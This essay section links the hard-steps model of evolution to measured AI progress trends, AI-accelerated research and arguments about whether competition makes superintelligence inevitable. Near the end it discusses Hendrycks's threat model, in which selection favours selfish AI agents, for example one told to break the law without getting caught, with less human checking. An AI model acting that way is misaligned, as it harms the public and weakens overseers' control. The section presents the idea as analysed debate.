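Carter proposed that evolution had to get through a few hard steps to produce a civilisation. A hard step is a change so unlikely that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson showed why the hardest steps needn't have taken the longest on Earth.

In an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote, people try to pick five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, and the expected times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Everyone has only one hour, and you hear only about those who open all five. One successful run might have these times:

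| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Time in a successful run (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.087 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.249 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.281 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.321 |

In successful runs, the two easy locks took roughly their usual times. The other three took about a quarter of an hour each, although one of them normally takes 100 times as long as another. Their times were similar because anyone who spent ten hours on a single lock had already failed. If the last lock were a million times harder, successes would be about a million times rarer, but the times in successful runs would hardly change.

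The general result takes only a little algebra. Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each billion years. Its chance of happening within T billion years is then about λT. With two steps, the chance that both happen is about λ₁T × λ₂T, but they come in the right order only half the time, so we divide by 2. With n steps, only one of the n! possible orders works:

P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

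The chance of finishing n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time a planet stays habitable. With three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has eight times the chance.

The difficulties λ₁ to λₙ affect how often evolution succeeds but not when the steps happen in a successful run. In those runs, the steps are spread like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the time left after the last step, and each gap has an average length of T/(n + 1).

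The chance that a successful planet finishes by some earlier time t is the ratio of the two chances, (t/T)ⁿ. If Earth is habitable for a total of 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, we finished after 4.4 billion years, so t/T is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Average gap (billion years) | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
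| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 1 in 5 billion |

With four hard steps, the average gap matches the time we have left, but any number from one to seven is quite compatible with that remaining time. Carter originally suggested one or two because he thought Earth had ten billion years in total and that only half had passed. Hundreds of hard steps are very implausible under the model, but it puts no limit on how hard a few steps were.

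It also limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. If there were four hard steps and the last has only just happened, there is about a 0.4 percent chance that another happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. So at most one hard step probably separates us from an ape. For the feasibility argument, this narrows down where a hidden difficulty could be.

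The hard-steps model predicts gaps that are equal on average but usually uneven in any one history, a distinction people sometimes miss. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the formula gives for five steps. But five random points on a 5.5-billion-year line would typically leave a shortest gap of about 0.15 billion years and a longest of about 2.2 billion, while the real gaps range only from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion. They are more even than the model predicts, perhaps partly because people choose candidates that are well spread out.

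### How slow the steps might be

Carter assumed hard steps exist and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead picked particular steps and used their dates to estimate how long each would usually take. They considered up to four: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language.

They began with almost no opinion about the usual waiting times, spreading their belief evenly over every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated that belief using the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that nobody could have observed a history that took too long. The table shows their results for three steps and leaves out sexual reproduction.

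| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all the steps in time | Belief before using the dates | Belief after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Better than 1 in 10¹² | 51% | 6% |
| Better than 1 in 10²⁴ | 84% | 30% |

The observable universe has very roughly 10²⁴ stars, so after the update there was a 70 percent chance that intelligence is too rare for us to expect other intelligent life there.

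The dates are strong evidence against fast steps. If complex cells usually evolved within ten million years, they would hardly ever have taken two billion. But the dates can't distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones. Wherever observers exist, a step that usually takes 100 billion years would look the same as one that usually takes a billion billion.

The most extreme conclusions therefore come from the starting beliefs rather than the fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how far someone would have to restrict the waiting times to avoid the result. With three steps and a maximum wait of 40 billion years for each, there would still be only a 10 percent chance that more than one planet in ten succeeds. They consider such a low maximum unrealistic, because a step might require many parts to come together by luck. If a step needed 80 independent yes-or-no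 features to be right at once, the odds would be about one in 10²⁴. Natural selection usually avoids such odds by building things up gradually, but biologists don't yet know whether it could do so for these steps.

A second, independent origin of a trait would rule out the possibility that it is extremely hard to evolve. Multicellular life, for instance, evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely. Finding complex cells a billion years earlier than expected would not be enough to rule this out. In the paper's analysis, adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) reverses the conclusion and makes reliable evolution likely.

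Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Tⁿ rule to make a prediction about other stars. A red dwarf can last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. If its planets were as suitable as Earth, two hard steps would be about 40,000 times as likely to happen there, and nearly all civilisations would orbit red dwarfs. Since ours doesn't, they expect astronomers to find that such planets are very poor places for complex life.

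The origin of life has some of the best evidence of being easy among the popular candidates. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) corrects for the possibility that life had to start early to leave time for us to evolve. Its formula favours a quick origin over a slow one by at least about four to one if the first traces of life date from 700 million years after the oceans formed, and by at least about 14 to one if they date from 200 million years after. This evidence is useful but can't rule out a rare event, and Brewer and colleagues also conclude that life's early start leaves pessimistic possibilities open. Even if life does start easily, that removes only one candidate from the list.

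### Waiting for oxygen

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence usually evolves quickly, because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why it would then have taken so long on Earth. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists know of several. For example, early Earth's air had no oxygen, so animals and people could not have lived there even if evolution could readily have produced them.

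The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for about the first half of Earth's history. Microbes then raised the level, but it stayed well below today's for a long time. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level to live somewhere permanently. Fires in the open air need about 88 percent. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only 400 to 420 million years ago, so the planet has been suitable for people for only about the last 9 percent of its history, which on this account is why we appeared so late.

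Mills and colleagues doubt that human intelligence or the older steps must have been unlikely just because each seems to have happened only once. Complex cells acquired the structures for photosynthesis directly from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. They then discovered that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done it separately 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have found out. Other steps may look unique because their early rivals left no descendants.

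Humans may not have been the first group to shut out its rivals. The first microbes to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others starting to do the same, and the oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Not everyone accepts such explanations for every step. Booth and Doolittle called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove their near relatives extinct.

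This model removes much of the support for hard steps, because Carter needed them to explain our late arrival. But it raises the question of why oxygen took about four billion years to reach modern levels, when the planet had only five or six billion. If geology and the sun have unrelated timescales, Carter's coincidence remains, but it now concerns the atmosphere instead of biology. Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved. They admit that they don't know how typical Earth is, and that unlikely geological changes could take the place of unlikely biological ones.

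Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that two of the steps were impossible until there was enough oxygen. This made fast steps much more plausible, but the analysis still gave a probability of over 60 percent to odds worse than one in 10¹². That result depends on starting beliefs that allow enormous waiting times, so it shows that hard steps are compatible with the oxygen explanation, but not that they are needed.

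We can apply the lock-picking formula to the period since oxygen became plentiful. If the right conditions began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.1 billion years, we used about 27 percent of the available time. The chance of finishing that early is 27 percent with one hard step, 7 percent with two and 2 percent with three. So if Mills and colleagues are right about this period, it probably included no more than one hard step, or perhaps two.

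Astronomers may eventually test the disagreement. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on old Earth-like planets. If photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step, most planets with life should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth.

### Language as a bottleneck

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were the two especially hard transitions. These closely resemble Carter's original candidates, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

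Both transitions require a code and an interpreter, and neither the code nor the interpreter is much use alone. Cells read genes with molecular machinery that the genes encode. Similarly, a new word is useless until other people understand it, and people have no reason to learn words that nobody uses. The code and interpreter also have to be stable enough to survive errors and cheats while they are still crude.

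Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to suggest that such transitions have the shape of a saddle. A marble released on the centre line rolls towards the middle, but a small nudge to either side sends it off the edge. In the same way, a species might develop richer communication and then settle into a way of life that works well without language. Honeybees tell one another where food is by dancing, but they can't put one message inside another, and the dance leaves no lasting record for later bees to improve. This could explain why so many clever animals have evolved without becoming like us.

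The proposal also exposes a limit of Carter's model, which assumes that a hard step remains possible for as long as the planet lasts. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that the genetic code may have had to appear early, before simpler chemistry became too well established to replace. A step with only one brief opportunity happens quickly or not at all. If its odds were one in a million, it would happen on about one planet in a million, and the inhabitants of that planet would find that it had happened quickly. So neither an early origin of life nor a fast final stage of human evolution proves that those steps were easy.

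Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture and don't estimate how often a species acquires language. Their argument gives a reason why language might be hard to acquire, but showing that it is rare would require a realistic model of how our ancestors came to have it, or evidence from other planets.

### Easy evolution would not show a drive

Even if Mills and colleagues are right that intelligence usually evolves once a planet has enough oxygen, that wouldn't establish the inherent-drive claim. They say that a suitable environment explains when an innovation appears, not why it evolves, and that they don't consider *Homo sapiens* inevitable. Oxygen removed an obstacle for beetles and fish as well as apes, but most of those lineages never developed large brains.

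The random walks described earlier showed that the highest of many lineages can climb a long way even if lineages have no general tendency to rise. A planet with millions of species could reliably produce intelligence in the same way. SIA doesn't change this, because it favours worlds with many observers, however those observers evolved.

An evolutionary drive towards intelligence could also exist even if intelligence almost never appears. For example, selection might push nearly every animal towards a larger brain, but animals might evolve on only one living planet in a billion.

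## What measured trends in AI can support

A record of AI progress is free of the bias that distorts the history of life, because nobody's existence depends on whether AI improves. If the models of 2025 had been no better than those of 2024, researchers would still have been there to report the lack of progress. People can also check forecasts about AI within months and find out which ones failed. But a trend in AI still depends on who chose the measure, whether it tracks the best system or the typical one, what causes the rise, and how far the forecast extends beyond the data.

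### Four measures of progress

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The nonprofit METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Remote Labor Index is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent does at least as well as a human professional.

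| Measure | Latest value | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest known run | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4, July 2025) | About fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| Time horizon at 50 percent success | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | Doubles about every 3.6 months |
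| Remote Labor Index | 41.3 percent (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Up from 2.5 percent in October 2025 |

Training compute is an input, and it has become a poor guide to how well models perform. Every 2026 Claude model on Epoch AI's list scores higher than Grok 4, though most of them were trained with no more than a fifth as much compute.

Epoch AI introduced the ECI in October 2025 because models were getting nearly full marks on one test after another. The index draws on more than three dozen tests and needs at least four results for each model. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, since a hard question is one that only strong models get right. For a companion index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula:

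P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula does not set a scale for ability, so Epoch AI sets one by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

To measure time horizons, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks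 of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scores can't keep rising this way for long, because they can't exceed 100 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often stop being informative within two years because models reach the top of the scale. Even a score of 100 percent would show only that agents match professionals on the projects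 in the index.

### The pace is better established than the level

METR had few long tasks for most of this period. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had doubled the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but these were still only 31 of its 228 tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was between five and 66 hours, Understanding AI reports. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

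The human times are uncertain too, since some people fail and some tasks have no successful human attempt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. The blogger couldn't rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

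Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time doesn't guarantee that models are overcoming the same amount of difficulty each month.

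### Who chose the measures, and when

METR published its method in March 2025 and Epoch AI published its index that October. By then, both organisations knew which older models people considered impressive, so the early part of each record, but not the later part, shares a weakness with Kurzweil's chart of milestones. Epoch AI fitted its trend line to models released up to June 2026, and the line predicted a best score of about 168 for the middle of November, with a 90 percent range from 164.5 to 174. The actual record was 174, so the forecast was too low and the result was only just within the range.

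Whether a trend shows acceleration depends more on the choice of subjects than on the choice of dates. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration in the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

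Models lag behind at other kinds of work. METR (2026) puts horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. In the same notes, METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's November update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

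The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI's work on freelance projects is as good as a professional's, rather than whether it matches a single correct answer. The index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, which is hard to explain if AI is improving only at problems that a computer can mark. But the client in a freelance project has already decided what they want, so the index doesn't test whether AI can choose a research direction.

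### The best models and the rest

Epoch AI draws its trend through models that set a record on release, so it follows the maximum, as Kurzweil's chart did. The history of life showed why that can mislead, since the maximum may rise while most lineages go nowhere. Epoch AI's full list allows a comparison with the bottom of the range:

| Release year | Lowest score on the list | Highest score on the list |
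|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 54.3 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 87.3 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 127.7 | 155.1 |
| 2026, to mid-August | 142.4 | 162.5 |

The weakest model listed for 2026 scores far higher than the best one from 2023. This rise in the minimum fits a driven trend by McShea's test. But the list is incomplete, which weakens the evidence. Many of the 2023 entries are tiny models from volunteers and small companies, and Epoch AI lists few of their recent equivalents. Still, the large companies' cheaper models have also improved. GPT-4o mini scored 126.9 in July 2024, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 149.3 less than two years later.

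### What moves the trend

People know much of what has driven progress in AI, whereas biologists had to infer what drove the growth of brains. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, while models not trained to reason this way improved by only six. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation on each answer, so nobody can attribute the whole change to one cause.

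Knowing what drives a trend lets people predict when it should slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that time horizons had been growing so fast because developers were rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, since that share can't exceed 100%. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown. The prediction may still prove right for 2027, or something else may now be driving the growth.

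Epoch AI also tested eight possible shapes for the curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each shape to the early data and scored it on how well it predicted later data. A pair of straight lines did best on the three measures that had accelerated, with the second line two to three times as steep as the first. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The data therefore fit both a single speed-up that is now over and one that is still going on, and these lead to similar forecasts for the next few months but completely different ones over ten years.

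### Extending the Epoch index by a year

Epoch AI's line reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026. Adding 14 points gives 182 for November 2027. Starting from the record of 174 instead gives 188, or 202 if the pace has doubled. The lowest and highest forecasts differ by 20 points, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, although all three extend the same data by only a year.

If the prediction of 188 is right, the best model of late 2027 would be ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 by about as much as GPT-5 Pro was ahead of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. This is a meaningful prediction of a large improvement, but we can't use it to determine whether the model would be superintelligent. The index's two fixed points are both AI models, and no score corresponds to an average person, a leading physicist or the best human performance in almost every cognitive task.

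Testing experts on the same questions would help but wouldn't be enough, because the index covers only abilities that someone has built a test for, and superintelligence also requires abilities that no test covers. The same gain on the index can also have very different effects. Suppose a 14-point gain multiplied the odds of a correct answer by ten. The model would go from 50 percent to 91 percent on one question, from 1 percent to 9 percent on a harder one, and from 99 percent to 99.9 percent on an easier one. How much those changes matter depends on the work. A programmer might hardly notice the last one, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needs a thousand correct steps in a row.

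Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for particular events instead. They suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend held, the horizon would grow from one working week to four in about seven months.

### The longer record of economic growth

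A separate argument uses the history of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted three modes of growth to estimates of the economy's size over two million years. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people hunted, and every 909 years once they farmed. Hanson's estimate for industry is 6.3 years, which is faster than the world economy has grown so far, because the model treats the present economy as still partly a farming one. Growth sped up by a factor of about 246 in the first transition and 144 in the second. Another speedup of that size would make the economy double every nine to 16 days. Hanson considered this only a weak suggestion, which seems right because the pattern has only two instances.

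David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used one continuous process instead of separate modes and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out its random shocks and a minor term, the model is:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Y is world output, and s and B are constants. If B were zero, output would grow exponentially. If B is positive, a larger economy grows at a faster percentage rate, so each doubling takes less time. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 20 years, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 68 years. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't expect output to become infinite, since nothing physical can, and took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could end in an explosion or a collapse.

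Nobody recorded world output for most of this period, so researchers multiply a guess at the population by a guess at income per person. Published estimates of the population in 10,000 BCE range from one million to ten million. With so few reliable early points, researchers can't tell whether growth accelerated smoothly, as Roodman's model assumes, or in jumps, as Hanson's does. They can calculate a date for the next acceleration from a smooth curve, but can only roughly estimate its size from a series of jumps.

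A forecast of the same kind has recently failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion people. Thorstad uses the forecast as a warning about extrapolating from rapid growth, and cites projections that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100 (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024).

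The usual explanation is that a feedback loop broke. More people had produced more inventions, which increased the food supply and let the population grow further, until richer families began having fewer children. Some economists think AI could restore the loop, because companies can spend extra income on more computers even if birth rates fall. The idea is reasonable, but it needs evidence about what AI can do, since Bronze Age population estimates show at most that such a loop once operated.

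### AI doing AI research

The corresponding loop in AI would be models helping to build better models. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is the company's estimate of its own work, and it depends on ratings from its own models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, including about 15 interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent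 of the current acceleration.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply about the researchers:

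1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If computing power normally supplies between a third and a half of progress and hasn't sped up, methods must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to two to three times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work.
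3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the second step depends heavily on assuming equal importance. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

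### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt such extrapolations. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person, which requires very fast growth to continue for a long time. Superintelligence, as defined here, requires much less, so someone could accept all five reasons and still expect AI to overtake the best people in almost every field.

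#### Extraordinary claims

In one of Bostrom's models of self-improvement, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims are initially so implausible that showing they are possible does little to support them. Chalmers, for example, supported his view that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

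A doubling of research speed is no longer hypothetical, and that should make self-improvement seem less far-fetched than it did in 2024. But METR's result covers only one company for about a year and is far short of a thousandfold increase. It supports a forecast of continued rapid progress much more strongly than a forecast of an explosion.

#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip makers' research fell eighteen-fold, but they kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by spending far more on research.

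AI might supply that extra effort itself. Suppose each doubling of capability multiplies the research needed for the next one by k, and the research developers can do each month by m. Each doubling then takes k/m times as long as the last. If k is 2 and m is 3, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8 and about 5.3, and all later ones happen within three years of the start. If k is 3 and m is 2, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI does more research every year. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, as Thorstad argues, but progress speeds up only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

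The evidence from 2026 favours a larger m than many people had assumed. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that a moderate rise in capability at Anthropic brought a large rise in research labour. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's report as showing no strong diminishing returns so far. This evidence is compatible with Thorstad's view, because he accepts that returns are often constant or even rising early in a field. The data can't yet show whether AI research is still at that stage.

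#### Bottlenecks

The slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest don't change, it runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects self-improvement to face the same limit, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build, however clever their designers are.

By the same arithmetic, if Claude's 26 percent of the work at Anthropic took no time and the other 74 percent went at its old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, either because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, which seems likely, or because the two figures measure different things.

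Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest version of the objection, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power accelerates too. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

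#### Physical limits

Chip makers face limits on heat, money and size. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. As in Kurzweil's dispute with Modis, the question is how far progress can go before these limits stop it. The human brain runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, so energy limits alone don't prevent machines from reaching human-level intelligence.

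Limits on chips also matter less while better methods supply much of the progress. For example, some Claude models outscore Grok 4 with less training compute. Methods also have limits, but nobody knows where those limits are.

#### Linear gains from exponential inputs

Thorstad's last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than the resources used to achieve it. Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said no plausible one existed.

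METR's time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but over the same period the ECI has risen in a straight line. Both measures cover many of the same models, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the units. Fithian found that equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty, which is a reason not to treat METR's units as the true ones.

The shape of the curve may not matter much for superintelligence. The ratings of chess programs rose roughly in a straight line while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, and the programs still surpassed the world champion and kept improving. A steady rise is enough to overtake people in any field where human ability stays about the same. How long that takes depends on the slope and the remaining distance, and the ECI gives only the slope.

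## Whether competition makes superintelligence inevitable

The measured trends in AI would end if people stopped paying for more chips and research. Some writers think nobody will stop, because anyone who stops will lose to those who continue. Like Dick's argument about societies, this argument relies on competition, not on a tendency built into evolution.

### Vinge's argument from rivalry

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.

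He applied the same reasoning to safety. He expected a superhuman machine built with strict rules to be clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

Vinge allowed that the singularity might be impossible. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain, and progress in hardware might have stalled before closing the gap. In that case, competition could not produce superintelligence. This outcome looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 1993.

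Vinge's argument is weaker when he extends it from one government to all of them. As he says, a ban in one country leaves its rivals free to continue. But if every government were terrified, they would all have a reason to agree on a ban, and if they could enforce it, no rival would get the technology first. Vinge would presumably reply that some governments would cheat. Whether they would depends on how easily the others could catch them, which varies a lot between technologies.

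He is right that restraint is fragile when it depends on separate, voluntary decisions. Suppose ten developers could each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of deciding not to. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With three developers, it is about 73 percent. Under an enforced agreement, each developer holds back partly because the others do, so the decisions are no longer independent and the chances can't simply be multiplied.

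### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks competition will also shape what AI systems are like. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, and argues that AI will meet all of them:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies and armies will want AI systems for different jobs, with different goals and limits.
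- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models and reuse the designs and data that worked.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Customers buy the more useful systems, and rival companies imitate them.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AI, by which he means AI that spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so its owner will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Companies will also save money by checking their agents' work less often and letting them make bigger decisions. Developers can produce new versions of software quickly, so all this could happen much faster than evolution in animals.

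The paper is mainly about how AI systems will behave, and largely assumes that they will become more capable. It matters for inevitability because if competition determines which systems survive, people may be building AI without anyone really choosing the result. But Hendrycks writes that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition, and he discusses regulation and other institutions that might help.

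### Breeding instead of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Their reply has four steps:

1. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum. Processes that meet them can still be more or less like evolution in the wild.
2. AI development is unlike it in several ways. Developers borrow from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, they make large planned changes, and they choose which versions to keep with a purpose in mind.
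3. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.
4. So meeting the conditions doesn't tell us whether AI will become selfish. That depends on what the people doing the selecting want.

They conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, but in a narrow sense, which covers only blind selection, to predict that AI will be selfish. This criticism seems correct. Animals usually count as domesticated if people control their reproduction, and AI has so far met that test. For example, people at OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4, so GPT-5 didn't result from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

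Hendrycks could answer that competing companies may produce dangerous systems even if none of them wants to. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer while companies and countries were competing. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and regulators set standards. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

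They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it can fail in many more ways and its own engineers don't fully understand it. But they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. This is only mildly reassuring, since a superintelligent system might be much harder to get rid of than a bad potato crop.

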